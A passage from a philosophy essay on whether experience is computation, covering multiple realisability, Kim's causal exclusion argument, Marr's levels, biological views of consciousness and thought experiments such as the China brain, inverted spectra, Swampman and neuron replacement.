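We still have to find the right level of detail within the chosen partition, for example single transistors or whole registers. Ma and Kanai think the system's own responses can determine this level. One proposed measure, effective information, favours the level at which we learn most about the system's next state by setting its present state. They argue that once the partition and the measure are fixed, everyone who applies the measure correctly should arrive at the same level.

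They also set two conditions for a computation that could be an experience. It has to stay the same when we rename the system's variables, as a triangle keeps its angles when we rename the axes. It also has to involve several variables that constrain one another, in a way that shows up when someone interferes with them. A metal strip that bends when it gets warm fails the second condition because it has only one variable. The sorter fails it too, because the register affects the gate but not the other way round.

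A Hopfield network, a simple recurrent network that settles into one of several stored patterns, meets both conditions. If someone changes one unit slightly, the others usually restore the pattern, while a larger change can move the whole network to a different pattern. Ma and Kanai do not think this makes the network conscious, because they consider the conditions necessary but not sufficient. They also note that in a standard transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, internal activity does not persist from one session to the next, so it lacks the required organisation at that timescale.

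Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner against accounts like Piccinini's, and their argument would also apply to Ma and Kanai's. They accept that a good computational description has to fit the mechanism it describes. But they think the physical facts do not settle which states to distinguish, where the system ends, or which physical changes count as steps in the computation, so someone has to decide. They argue that even a description that fits well is still a description, just as a well-drawn map is still a map. They add that two different machines can perform the same computation only if the computation is an abstract type that both belong to, and that someone has to decide what belongs to the type.

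The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski suggests that an evolved mechanism performs whichever computation helped the organism survive. Bishop and Nasuto reply that evolution would not settle which computation that is, because natural selection favours mechanisms that work, and several computational descriptions can fit the same useful mechanism.

The two sides agree that identifying a computation takes choices, but they disagree about whether these choices make the computation itself depend on the observer. Lerchner argues that they do, because picking out a physical state as part of a computation already means labeling it. Ma and Kanai reply that picking out a state by what it does when someone intervenes is different from labeling it, because we can turn out to be wrong about what it does. This seems correct, and it answers Lerchner's example of the melody. It is a weaker answer to Bishop and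 Nasuto, because several ways of dividing up a system can pass every test. For example, both groupings of the three voltages make only true predictions about the gate.

There can still be a fact about what the gate computes. A river's length depends on where geographers decide the river ends and the sea begins, but once they have decided, its length is a fact about the river. Likewise, it is a fact that the gate computes AND under one grouping and OR under the other, whether or not anyone has considered either grouping.

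This may be enough for a science of computation, but the strong thesis needs more, because whether someone is in pain does not depend on where a theorist draws the boundary of their nervous system. Ma and Kanai claim only that there is a fact about the computation *given* a well-tested partition, and say they have no principle by which the system itself would select one. A defender can answer that all the computations are really there, and that a theory of consciousness will identify which are experiences, much as biology identifies which chemical processes in a stomach are digestion. But if several overlapping computations in one brain met the theory's conditions, there would be several experiences where the person reports one. Kanai and Ma would allow this for different levels of detail. Integrated information theorists rule it out with their exclusion postulate, but the postulate selects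 a system by its physical causes and effects, not by what it computes.

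## Whether the same experience can occur in different materials

Suppose the growers buy a second fruit-sorting machine. The register R in the first machine is a circuit that holds three volts or none, while in the second it is a valve that is open or shut, and water pressure moves the gates. Both machines follow the same rules, so they perform the same computation in different materials. If an experience is a computation, the same experience could also occur in creatures made of different materials.

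Many philosophers think the possibility of the same experience occurring in different materials supports computational functionalism, because the older view that experiences are neural states seems to rule out pain in any creature without neurons like ours. But this possibility is also a problem for the claim that an experience is identical to data. Three volts and an open valve are different things, so one experience cannot be identical to both.

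### Pain in mammals and octopuses

The standard argument comes from Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, a paper that first appeared in 1967:

1. If pain is a brain state, there is a single physical and chemical state that every creature in pain is in, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in.
2. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all feel pain.
3. Their brains are so different that they are unlikely to share such a state.
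4. So pain is probably not a brain state.

The first premise only states what it would mean for pain to be a brain state. Putnam adds that the state would have to occur in any extraterrestrial that could feel pain. He offers no evidence for the second premise and says only that octopuses "certainly feel pain".

The third premise is an empirical claim about biology, and Putnam admits that it could be false. The eyes of octopuses and mammals have almost the same structure, although they evolved separately and from different kinds of cell. Evolution might likewise have produced the same physical state for pain everywhere. But the brain-state theorist has to say this about every mental state, so the general theory would be false if hunger, for instance, corresponded to different physical states in a mammal and an octopus. The theorist could call "the mammal's state or the octopus's state" a single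 physical state, but Putnam dismisses this as ad hoc.

He then argues that a functional account works better than a chemical one. We judge an animal to be thirsty if it looks for water and stops looking once it has drunk enough. Similar behaviour gives us some reason to expect similar functional organisation, but much less reason to expect similar chemistry.

This reasoning is more convincing for thirst as a drive than for what thirst feels like. An octopus's behaviour can show that it has a state with the role of pain, but it can't show that the state feels like human pain unless role determines feeling, which is what functionalists about experience are trying to establish. Functionalists can reply that we also rely on behaviour when we attribute pain to other people. But other people have brains like ours, so we can't learn from their case whether behaviour would be enough without a similar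 brain.

Putnam's definition creates another difficulty because he assumed that a creature's machine table would specify its sense organs and motor organs in physical terms. An octopus cannot wince, so it cannot share a table that lists wincing as an output. To let humans and octopuses share a state, a functionalist has to describe the inputs and outputs more generally, perhaps as "damage" and "withdrawal".

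### How finely to compare

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) think that Putnam's argument looks strong because philosophers compare mental states loosely and brain states strictly. Philosophers say that a human and an octopus are both hungry despite differences in what the two eat and how they look for it, but they treat any difference between the two brains as a difference in brain state.

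If we compare mental states as strictly or as loosely as we compare brain states, each mental state goes with one brain state. Under a strict comparison, octopus hunger and human hunger are different mental states and different brain states, while under a loose one the two animals may share both.

Bechtel and Mundale support this with examples of how neuroscientists work. Early in the twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann mapped the cortex of 55 species and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded. Researchers now study vision in macaques and apply the results to people, and they average brain scans from people whose brains differ. These methods would be hard to explain if each species or person used a different part of the brain for the same task.

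But Brodmann's species were all mammals, so we can infer little from his success about octopuses or bees. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives memory as a possible case of multiple realisability, since humans rely on the hippocampus and bees on mushroom bodies, a very different kind of structure.

Bechtel and Mundale also point out that neuroscientists use psychological function to decide where one brain area ends and another begins. This helps the functionalist. If two areas count as the same because they do the same job, then "activity in that area" is partly a functional description, so a functionalist can agree that hunger is activity of that kind.

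### Corkscrews and rewired brains

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro accept that multiple realisation sometimes occurs, but argue that clear cases are rarer than most philosophers think. They use corkscrews to explain what would count, an example Levin (2016) describes in a review of *The Multiple Realization Book*. A waiter's corkscrew has one hinged lever and another kind has two. They pull out corks in different ways, so they are two realisations of a corkscrew. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design count as the same realisation, because the metal makes no relevant difference to how they work.

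Polger and Shapiro, in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, state the test more exactly. Things of types A and B are different realisations of a kind if they meet four conditions:

- One scientific classification puts As and Bs in the same kind.
- Another puts them in different kinds.
- The features that separate them in the second classification are among those that put them together in the first.
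- The differences between them are more than ordinary variation within the kind.

The last condition rules out, for example, two crows' wings with different numbers of feathers. The two sorters seem to pass the test. An engineer would classify a circuit and a valve differently, and each register can control a gate because of its voltage or water pressure.

Polger and Shapiro find a natural example in eyes, since insects have compound eyes and mammals have camera-like eyes. They find examples from the mind less convincing. They point out that the rewired ferrets saw well only to the degree that their auditory cortex had come to resemble visual cortex. Memory occurs in sea slugs, mice and people, but they think the word covers several different mental states. A review for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS) raises the possibility that the shortage of natural examples counts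 against their test instead.

Levin thinks many of their criticisms of the early functionalists succeed, but worries that they make it too easy for a mental state to be identical to a neural one. They say we cannot just assume that a machine with a mind like ours would have parts relevantly different from a brain's. But if silicon circuits can be relevantly like neurons, a "neural" state can occur in silicon, and it is hard to see what a functionalist would disagree with.

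Kenneth Aizawa, who replied to Bechtel and Mundale in *Neuroscience and multiple realization* (2009), thinks the rewired ferrets are a poor example, because evolution never prepared ferrets for such surgery. In a comment on Polger and Shapiro's post, he suggests instead the reflex that moves our eyes to keep an image steady when we move our heads. A child's head grows, so the mechanism has to change for the reflex to keep working. Natural selection favours bodies that can do the same job despite such changes. Polger and Shapiro answer that multiple realisation was supposed to prevent scientists from reducing one science to another, and that nobody has thought this kind of variation does so.

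A functionalist can also say that rarity doesn't matter, because the view requires only that the same mental state *could* occur in different materials. Life on Earth evolved using only cells, so we should expect few clear examples among animals. But imagining a silicon creature in pain is not much evidence that one could exist. Polger and Shapiro think even claims about what is possible here need scientific evidence.

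Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, suspect that most philosophers accept multiple realisability because they think of the mind as a computer and know that the same program can run on different machines. Anyone who accepts it for this reason cannot use it as evidence that the mind is computational, because the reason already assumes that. Polger and Shapiro also warn against concluding too quickly that a process is a computation because scientists can describe it as computing. For example, we could describe a stomach as computing a function from undigested food to digested food.

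### Whether a role can cause anything

Even if pain can occur in different materials, functionalists disagree about what the pain is in each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes role functionalists, who identify pain with having some state that fills the pain role, from realiser functionalists such as Lewis, who identify it with whatever state fills that role.

Role functionalism allows humans, octopuses and Martians to share a single property, pain. Its difficulty is that this property may not do anything. In the electrical sorter, three volts in R are enough to open the left gate. If we add that R is in *some state or other* that opens the left gate, we do not seem to have found another cause. Jaegwon Kim made this into a general argument:

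1. When someone in pain winces, a neural event is enough to cause the wince.
2. If pain is a role, it is distinct from the neural event.
3. Events do not normally have two separate causes that would each have been enough.
4. So pain does not cause the wince.

This is a bigger problem for experience than for the sorter's data, because if the argument is sound and hurting is a role, hurting does not help cause people to say that something hurts.

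One reply is that a cause should be whatever made the difference. R would have opened the gate at 2.9 volts as well as at 3, so the exact voltage did not make the difference, and "R was high" is a better explanation. However, this reply only justifies replacing the exact voltage with a range of voltages, which is still a physical property that the water-driven sorter lacks. It doesn't show that what the two machines have in common makes a difference in either of them.

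Functionalists can also object that Kim's argument would rule out causation by hearts and genes, which biologists say cause things even though they depend on more basic physical processes. Kim would answer that we can identify the causal powers of each particular heart with those of its parts. But if we do the same for pain, the cause is again the physical state that fills the role. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, Kim concludes that physicalists who accept multiple realisability must either deny that mental properties make a causal difference or identify them with physical ones.

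### Jade and Martian pain

If pain is whatever state fills the functional role, then it can cause a wince, but human pain and octopus pain may be different states.

Kim compared pain with jade. What people call jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but have different chemical structures. Suppose a geologist finds that a thousand pieces of jade all have a certain property, but every piece happens to be jadeite. The geologist has learned something about jadeite, but has no good reason to expect the same of nephrite. Kim concluded that jade is not a proper scientific kind, and that pain isn't one either if it is realised by very different physical states. Human pain and Martian pain would then belong to separate sciences.

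Jerry Fodor replied that Kim, in comparing pain to jade, assumes what he needs to show. "Jade" is just a name for two minerals, whereas psychologists may discover laws about pain that hold whatever realises it. If every creature in pain learned to avoid the cause, for example, that would be a law about pain itself. Such laws might justify treating pain as a single kind in psychology, but because they concern what pain does, they would not establish whether it feels the same in each case.

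David Lewis accepted that pain is a different physical state in different creatures. In a 1980 paper, he imagined a Martian who has no neurons. When someone pinches the Martian's skin, fluid fills small cavities in his feet, and this makes him groan, writhe and try to stop the pinching. Lewis thought the Martian is in pain, and that his pain is the filling of the cavities, just as ours is presumably the firing of certain neurons.

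On this view, "pain" works somewhat like "the winning number", which can be 17 in one lottery and 42 in another without 17 being 42. Lewis made the reference of "pain" depend on the population because he also wanted to allow for a madman whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays the pain role in *most* people.

Lewis holds that to be in pain is to feel pain, so a theory of which states are pains already covers what they are like. His critics reply that such a theory may leave open whether two pains feel alike. If human pain is neural firing and Martian pain is fluid in the feet, the two may have nothing in common except what they do, just as two winning lottery numbers may have nothing in common except that they won.

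A defender of the claim that experience is data can try to combine the two versions by distinguishing particular events from kinds. A particular 1 in the electrical sorter is a particular voltage, and a particular 1 in the other sorter is the open state of a particular valve. Both are 1s because of their role. Similarly, each particular pain could be a particular physical event, which would let it cause a wince, and it would be a pain because of its role.

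This answers the objection that one experience can't be both a voltage and a valve position, but does not fully answer Kim. We can still ask whether the event caused the wince *because it hurt*. If hurting is the event's role, the event's physical properties seem to have caused the wince on their own. If hurting is instead one of those physical properties, a creature without that property doesn't hurt, even if its computation is the same as ours.

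### Which level of description

A functionalist who claims that two creatures share an experience because they have the same organisation has to say how much of their organisation must match. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can describe an information-processing system. The highest specifies the function, meaning which output the system gives for each input. Marr confusingly called this the computational level. The next specifies the algorithm, meaning the steps that turn the input into the output. The lowest describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

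*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* illustrates the difference between function and algorithm with two ways of sorting a list. Bubble sort compares neighbouring numbers and swaps those in the wrong order, so it changes 3, 1, 2 into 1, 3, 2 and then into 1, 2, 3. Merge sort splits the list, here into 3 and 1, 2, and builds a new one by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two parts' first numbers. It also gives 1, 2, 3, but never produces the list 1, 3, 2. For a thousand numbers, bubble sort may need 499,500 comparisons, while merge sort needs fewer than 10,000.

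Many physical systems can run the same algorithm, and many algorithms can compute the same function:

*same physical organisation → same algorithm → same function*

Systems with the same algorithm also have the same function, but different algorithms can compute the same function. So if matching functions were enough for matching experiences, matching algorithms would be enough too. A functionalist has to find the *coarsest* level at which a match guarantees the same experience. If two brains always gave the same answers when sorting colours but used different methods, that difference could make their experiences differ if the coarsest level is the algorithm, but not if it is the function.

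The hierarchy that Chandaria and colleagues proposed in September 2026 extends Marr's three levels to five:

| Level | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | What the systems do in response to their inputs |
| Computational | How they process information |
| Intrinsic causal-structural | How their physical parts affect one another |
| Organismic | How a whole organism is organised |
| Organism-environment | How an organism and its surroundings interact |

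They argue that much of the disagreement about AI consciousness is about which of these levels matters. In illustrative calculations for current language models, their estimated probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how they read the evidence and how much weight they gave each level. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the result is to assumptions and is not an established estimate.

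A functionalist can't choose a level of description just because it gives the desired answer about octopuses or computers. If experience is fixed at the behavioural level, an enormous lookup table could share a person's experiences. If it is fixed at a very fine level, two people might not share any, because no two brains have exactly the same connections. The computational level seems a reasonable compromise, but that isn't evidence that experience is fixed there.

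Algorithms are usually defined without reference to how long each step takes, so a machine that took a century over each step could run the same algorithm as a brain. Someone who doubts that the machine would have a toothache could say that experience also requires the steps to happen at roughly the right speed. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* says that adding such requirements breaks with the letter of computational functionalism, but arguably not with its spirit.

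The same paper lists "slicing" among fourteen kinds of objection to digital consciousness. To illustrate it, we can pretend that the water-driven sorter's computation is an experience. Someone slides a thin sheet down the middle of every pipe and valve, so that each half carries out the whole computation. If there was one experience before and there are two now, a sheet that left the flow unchanged has created an experience. If there were two all along, there seems to be no limit to how many there were, because we could have divided the pipes in other ways. Computationalists can reply that the sheet does change something, because blocking one side of a pipe would no longer affect the flow on the other side. But this again makes the number of experiences depend on what would have happened if someone had interfered.

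### The case for living brains

Some philosophers and scientists think experience depends on a level of organization so fine, or so closely tied to life, that ordinary computers cannot match it.

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Seth argues that consciousness is more likely to depend on life than on computation. In his wider work, he starts from the idea that brains evolved to keep bodies alive. A brain constantly predicts and regulates things like heartbeat, temperature and energy supply, and Seth thinks that emotions and the basic feeling of being a living self come from this regulation. The regulation extends down to the metabolism of single cells, which have to keep rebuilding themselves to survive. A computer program can stop for a week and carry on from the same place, but a cell that stops metabolising usually dies. Seth therefore sees no clear line in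 the brain between the process that matters and the material that carries it out.

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, suggests that experience depends partly on electrical rhythms that spread across large areas of the brain. Neurons take part in these rhythms as well as sending signals to particular neighbours. A computer could store numbers that describe such a rhythm, but its own electrical activity would not have that rhythm. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* calls his view fine-grained functionalism. He need not think that carbon is special, and a different kind of machine, built to have the right rhythms itself, might meet his requirements.

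Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues from within functionalism that few materials could do what a brain does. Real neurons are harder to replace with a chip than textbook neurons, which just receive signals and either fire or don't. Real neurons also respond to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through the surrounding tissue, and to chemicals from neighbouring cells called astrocytes. Some molecules do more than one job. ATP, for example, supplies cells with energy and also acts as a signal between them. Since a brain's metabolism and information processing depend on each other in this way, a replacement part would have to reproduce many chemical effects at once, and at the right speed. Cao notes that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a huge amount of computing.

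Cao is more optimistic about narrow abilities, such as recognising objects in pictures, because fewer of the brain's properties matter for them. She also quotes a possible reply from the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who compares the brain to a tornado. A tornado keeps its spiral shape while the air in it constantly changes. Similarly, the pattern that matters in a brain might be larger than the chemical details and survive changes in them. Cao doubts that we will find such patterns for a whole mind.

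### Two claims about biology

Arguments of this kind can support two quite different conclusions:

| | Only biology can perform the function | Function is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Could functionalism be true? | Yes | No |
| What about a silicon system with the same function as a brain? | There can be no such system | It might have no experience |
| What would count against the claim? | Building a non-living system that performs the function | Showing that function determines experience |

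Cao argues for something close to the first claim. She says in a note that her argument is about whether a brain's functional organisation could occur in other materials, and that it is compatible with the view that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences. If she is right, functionalism could still be true, but it would imply little about machines, because no machine made of ordinary electronics will have the right organisation.

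Seth's appeal to life can support either claim. If metabolism matters because of what it contributes to the brain's activity, he agrees with Cao that the function is hard to reproduce. If metabolism would still matter when a machine reproduced all of that activity without it, he rejects functionalism. Bishop and Nasuto, who also appeal to metabolism, clearly reject the computational version of functionalism.

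Critics ask what evidence there is that these biological features matter to *experience*. Chemistry clearly affects what people feel. For example, adenosine builds up in the brain during the day and makes people sleepy, and coffee keeps them awake because caffeine blocks adenosine's effects. But adenosine works by changing how neurons respond, and a functionalist would count those changes as part of what the brain does. The effect of coffee is therefore a reason to include more of the brain's chemistry in the function, but it isn't evidence that experience requires anything beyond that function.

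Metabolism alone can't explain the difference between conscious and unconscious states. Liver cells metabolise, and so do neurons during dreamless sleep. A biological naturalist can answer that life is necessary for experience but not sufficient, as fuel is necessary for a car to move. We know that a car needs fuel because we have seen cars stop without it. But nobody has seen a nonliving system that does everything a brain does, so the fact that every creature we know to be conscious is alive is weak evidence that consciousness requires life.

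Computationalists need evidence too. Every creature we know to be conscious has both the computation and the living tissue, so observation does not favor the claim that the computation is enough over the claim that the tissue is needed.

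## Cases in which function and experience are said to come apart

Since observation cannot separate the computation from the living tissue, philosophers use thought experiments. In some, a person's functional organisation stays the same while the experience disappears or changes. In others, the experience stays the same while the person's history or surroundings change. If any of these cases is really possible, at least part of the strong thesis is false.

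### A nation that works like a brain

Crude functional definitions of pain are easy to satisfy. *Liberalism missing qualia* reports Ned Block's point that a simple machine with artificial skin, a brow and a tape recording of "ouch" could meet such a definition without being in pain. Functionalists answer that the real role of pain is far more complicated.

Block then imagines a highly complex system in which the government of China agrees to realise a human mind for an hour. Each of a billion people gets a radio and simple rules for which signals to send in response to those they receive, and together they control an artificial body as neurons control a human one. The system has the same functional organisation as a person but supposedly lacks experience. In an extract titled *The China Brain*, Block says there is "prima facie doubt" whether there is anything it is like to be such a system,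 and his argument depends on that doubt. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* grants that the population is too small and that people would get bored and careless. But the scenario is coherent, and if such a system would not have mental states like ours, almost every kind of functionalism is false.

Paul and Patricia Churchland tried to weaken the intuition with a calculation. According to Sayan's *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (1987), they argued that an adequate model of the mind would need at least 10 to the power of 30 million people, which is about the number of total states of a system with a hundred million two-state parts. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so we shouldn't put much trust in our intuitions about whether it would be conscious. However, if each person stands in for a neuron instead of a line in a machine table, about a hundred billion people would be enough.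 A crowd that size, roughly twelve times the world's population, is not much harder to imagine than a billion people.

A better reply is that the same intuition fails for brains. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, points out that it seems just as odd that a hundred billion neurons should produce experience, and yet they do. This is a good reason not to rely on the intuition, but it isn't evidence that the nation is conscious, because each of us knows from our own case that a brain can have experiences and has no comparable knowledge about a nation.

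Functionalists can also accept that the nation might have a headache that none of its citizens feels. They could avoid this conclusion by ruling that nothing with conscious parts can itself be conscious. But that rule implies that your experience would end if a tiny intelligent creature replaced one of your neurons and did exactly what the neuron had done.

### A mind on paper

Chalmers suggests gradually replacing the nation with a single person. The citizens take over one another's jobs and keep written records of each neuron's state, until one clerk does all the work with a pen and a huge stack of paper. If a second of brain activity takes a thousand updates for each of a hundred billion neurons, and the clerk makes one update a second, the clerk would need about three million years to work through one second of a headache.

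The organisation again stays the same, but most people intuitively think there is no headache. This intuition is awkward for the strong thesis because the ink counts as data.

Chalmers accepts that the system would have experiences if the marks on the paper preserve its causal organisation. He does not expect the clerk to have them, since the clerk only passes effects from one mark to another. A functionalist who finds this unbelievable can deny that the marks preserve the organisation, because neurons act on one another and marks on paper do nothing until somebody reads them. But neurons also need intermediaries, such as the chemicals that cross the gaps between them, and it is hard to say why a clerk is a worse intermediary than a chemical. A functionalist could also exclude the clerk by requiring a minimum speed, but would then have to explain why a process that produces a headache at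 normal speed would not produce one when run slowly.

### Swapping colours

In 1689, John Locke imagined that a violet might give one person the experience that a marigold gives another, and vice versa. Both people would have learned to call violets blue and marigolds yellow, so they would sort flowers in the same way and never disagree about a colour. The case is meant to show that phenomenal character can differ while function stays the same. The argument depends on the premise that such a swap would not affect what anyone says or does.

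The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* explains why this premise is hard to defend for human colour vision. We can arrange hues in a circle, with red opposite green and blue opposite yellow. The simplest swap gives each hue the experience that normally goes with its opposite. But the most saturated, or vivid, yellows are lighter than the most saturated blues. A person with swapped colours would judge these blues to be lighter than the yellows, and other people would notice.

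The circle is also uneven, since people can distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten between blue and red and seven between yellow and green. After the swap, the ten would have to share seven experiences, so the person would confuse some purples that everyone else can tell apart.

The psychologist Stephen Palmer identified three swaps that avoid the problem with light, vivid yellows. One reverses red and green, another reverses blue and yellow together with black and white, and the third does both. Other asymmetries remain a problem for all three. Dark yellow looks like a different colour, brown, while dark blue still looks blue. Pale bluish red is pink, but pale greenish yellow looks much like vivid greenish yellow.

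Sundström (2002), in *An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion*, describes the general pattern of these objections. An undetectable swap requires two sets of experiences that differ in quality but have the same structure, and asymmetries among colours suggest that they cannot exchange places without changing that structure.

Defenders of the inverted spectrum reply that functionalism is about every possible mind, so a single clear case, human or not, would refute it. Sydney Shoemaker considered people who see only black, white and shades of grey, since swapping light and dark seems to preserve all the relations between the shades. Block imagined people, perhaps genetically engineered, who lack the asymmetries of our color vision. *Why asymmetries in color space cannot save functionalism* (1999) adds that these asymmetries come from the contingent make-up of human visual systems, so functionalists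 are not entitled to rely on them. But Hilbert and Kalderon argue that any possible range of color experiences must be asymmetrical.

*The scrambling theorem* (2006) claims to prove that symmetry is irrelevant. According to the theorem, it is logically possible to rearrange colour experiences in any way that uses each exactly once, so experiences are not identical to functional relations. Someone with scrambled colours might experience green when looking at an orange and red when looking at a tomato, and still say that the two look similar. But such a proof has to treat experiences and functional relations as separate sets of things, which an identity theorist denies. The scrambled person would also be badly wrong about which of their own experiences are alike, a kind of mistake that Locke's case did not seem to require.

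Representationalists also have difficulty with swapped colours, because two people looking at the same violet seem to represent the same colour even though their experiences differ. *Inversion against intentionalism* lists three replies: the swap is impossible, the two experiences differ in some other part of their content, or one of the two people is wrong about the violet. On the third reply, it would be hard to say who is wrong, since nothing in Locke's story favours either person.

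### Matching colours without labels

Kawakita's team tested whether people's colours have enough asymmetry for us to identify each one by its relations to the others. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my “red” your “red”?*, asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people how different pairs of colours looked. There were 93 colours. The researchers combined the answers of groups of 128 people to estimate a distance between every two colours, and a program then tried to match one group's colours with another's without knowing which was which. In essence, it looked for the matching Γ that makes this sum as small as possible:

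*Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ*

Here *Dᵢⱼ* is the distance between colours *i* and *j* in one group, *D′ₖₗ* is the distance between colours *k* and *l* in the other, and *Γᵢₖ* is the weight the program gives to matching *i* with *k*. The sum is over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*.

Suppose one group's distances are 1 between red and orange, 4 between orange and blue, and 5 between red and blue. If another group has three unlabelled colours with the same distances, only one matching fits. But if the distances were 2, 2 and 4, swapping the two end colours would fit equally well. So the method can pick out the right matching only if the colours are arranged unevenly.

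The researchers repeated each comparison with 20 random pairs of groups and obtained these averages:

| Groups compared | Correct match ranked first | Correct match in top three | Correct match in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

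The typical and colour-blind groups did not match even though their judgements were quite similar overall, with a correlation of 0.66 between the distances for one pair of groups. The match probably failed because reds and greens were close together for the colour-blind groups and far apart for the typical groups.

This is good evidence that human colours are uneven enough to make a perfect swap difficult. If one group had seen yellow where the other saw blue, and had judged similarity accordingly, the program should have matched one group's blue with the other's yellow. But the groups were random samples, so they would still have matched if one person in ten had swapped colours, because each group would have contained about the same share of such people.

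To rule that out, the researchers would have to compare individuals. Each participant judged at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, and the researchers estimate they would need more than 4,000 judgements from each person. They plan follow-up studies of this kind, according to a University of Tokyo press release.

Even a perfect match between two people's judgements of colour similarity would not prove that they have the same experiences. Kawakita and colleagues treat such a match as necessary but not sufficient, and they warn that the judgements may partly reflect what people know about colours, not how the colours look. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, another study by members of the team, compared people's judgements with those of the language model GPT-4. The model's judgements could be matched with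 those of people with typical vision, but not with those of colour-blind people. The researchers do not conclude that language models see colours. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen also uses language models to argue that a match does not prove shared experience, in response to press reports that it did. A functionalist can add that judging similarity is only a small part of how a person uses colour data.

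### Swampman and Inverted Earth

Other cases keep the brain the same and change its history or surroundings. In Donald Davidson's 1987 story, lightning strikes a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, called Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and talks to his friends, and nobody notices a difference.

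Swampman, Davidson's imagined physical duplicate of himself, has Davidson's dispositions but none of his past. Consumer theories hold that content comes from what helped a creature's ancestors or from what the creature has learned, so they imply that nothing in Swampman's head represents anything yet. If an experience's character is its content, they also imply that he has no experiences. But most people find it hard to believe that Swampman would feel nothing if he stubbed his toe. Anyone who rejects this view because of that judgement is assuming that a brain's present state is enough for experience.

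Block's Inverted Earth, from 1990, tests the effect of surroundings. Everything on this planet has the opposite colour to its counterpart here, so the sky is yellow and grass is red. The inhabitants also use colour words the opposite way round, and call their yellow sky "blue". Scientists kidnap a man while he is asleep, put permanent colour-inverting lenses in his eyes and take him there. When he wakes up, the lenses cancel out the changed colours, and he notices nothing. *Inverted earth* (2009) divides the story into stages, which we can compare using the sky:

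| | Colour of the sky | Signals from his eyes | What his visual state represents | What the sky looks like to him, according to Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Earth | Blue | Those for blue | Blue, correctly | Blue |
| First morning on Inverted Earth | Yellow | Those for blue | Blue, wrongly | Blue |
| Many years later | Yellow | Those for blue | Yellow, correctly | Blue |

Block thinks the content changes because the man has spent years looking at, talking about and acting on yellow skies. But his brain receives the same signals as before, and the sky never begins to look different to him. If that is right, the same kind of experience can have different contents.

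*Inverted earth* points out that the story can also be used against the claim that content fixes character. When the man was on Earth, lemons looked yellow to him and his visual state represented them as yellow. Many years later, his visual state represents the sky as yellow too, but the sky looks blue to him, so his experience differs even though the content is the same.

It is debatable whether the content would change. If it would, and experience is content, the sky slowly turns from blue to yellow for him without his noticing. If it would not, he is wrong about the colour of almost everything for the rest of his life, although he gets along well. Bain discusses problems for both answers in *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases* and argues that externalists, who think content depends partly on things outside the head, can overcome them.

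### Two people in the same brain state

Swampman and Inverted Earth bring out the main tension in the strong thesis:

1. What an experience is like depends only on its content.
2. Content depends partly on history or surroundings.
3. Two people in the same brain state can have different histories or surroundings.
4. So two people in the same brain state could have different experiences, or one of them could have none.

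The third claim is hard to deny, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up one of the first two.

Dretske accepted the conclusion, and Tye also holds that what an experience is like depends partly on things outside the head. A theory that bases sensory content on natural selection has an easy answer to Inverted Earth, because moving a man to another planet does not change what his visual states evolved to do. But if a species had evolved there with inverting lenses in its eyes, one of its members could have the same brain state as someone on Earth and, on such a theory, a different experience. Chalmers also finds it implausible that the distant past could affect present experience without leaving some physical trace.

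Another answer is to drop the claim that content depends on history and define use as what a system is now disposed to do with its data. On this view, Swampman has the same experiences Davidson had, and the sky still looks blue to the traveller because his brain still treats the signals the same way. This answer fits computational functionalism best, since which computation a system performs now does not depend on how the system came about.

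It makes content less definite, though. The growers' sorter and the photographer's sorter do exactly the same things, so their registers would have to represent the same thing, and the machines' purposes could no longer settle whether that is redness or ripeness. This may not matter much for experience, because a tomato looks red whatever colour vision evolved for. Error is a bigger problem. When a green apple under a red lamp puts a 1 in the register, present dispositions do not determine whether the register misrepresents the apple or correctly represents the light. A theory could perhaps tie error to what would keep a system alive from now on, but while that might work for Swampman, who needs food like anyone else, it would not work for the sorter, which does not need anything.

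Block gives up the claim that experience depends only on content. The traveller's experience of the sky can then represent yellow while the sky still looks blue, and Swampman can have a toothache that represents nothing. But if Block is right, the two halves of the strong thesis are largely independent. Use could still give data its meaning, but that meaning would not determine what having the data is like.

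### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers gives two arguments that cases like the unconscious nation and the inverted spectrum would never occur. He accepts that we can describe them without contradiction, but claims that they would break the laws of nature that actually link experience to the physical world.

His first argument assumes that experience can be absent and tries to show that this has implausible consequences:

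1. Suppose that Robot has the same functional organisation as a conscious person, but has silicon chips instead of neurons and no experience.
2. Surgeons could turn the person into a copy of Robot by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job. The functional organisation would stay the same throughout.
3. Somewhere along the way, experience would either vanish all at once or gradually fade.
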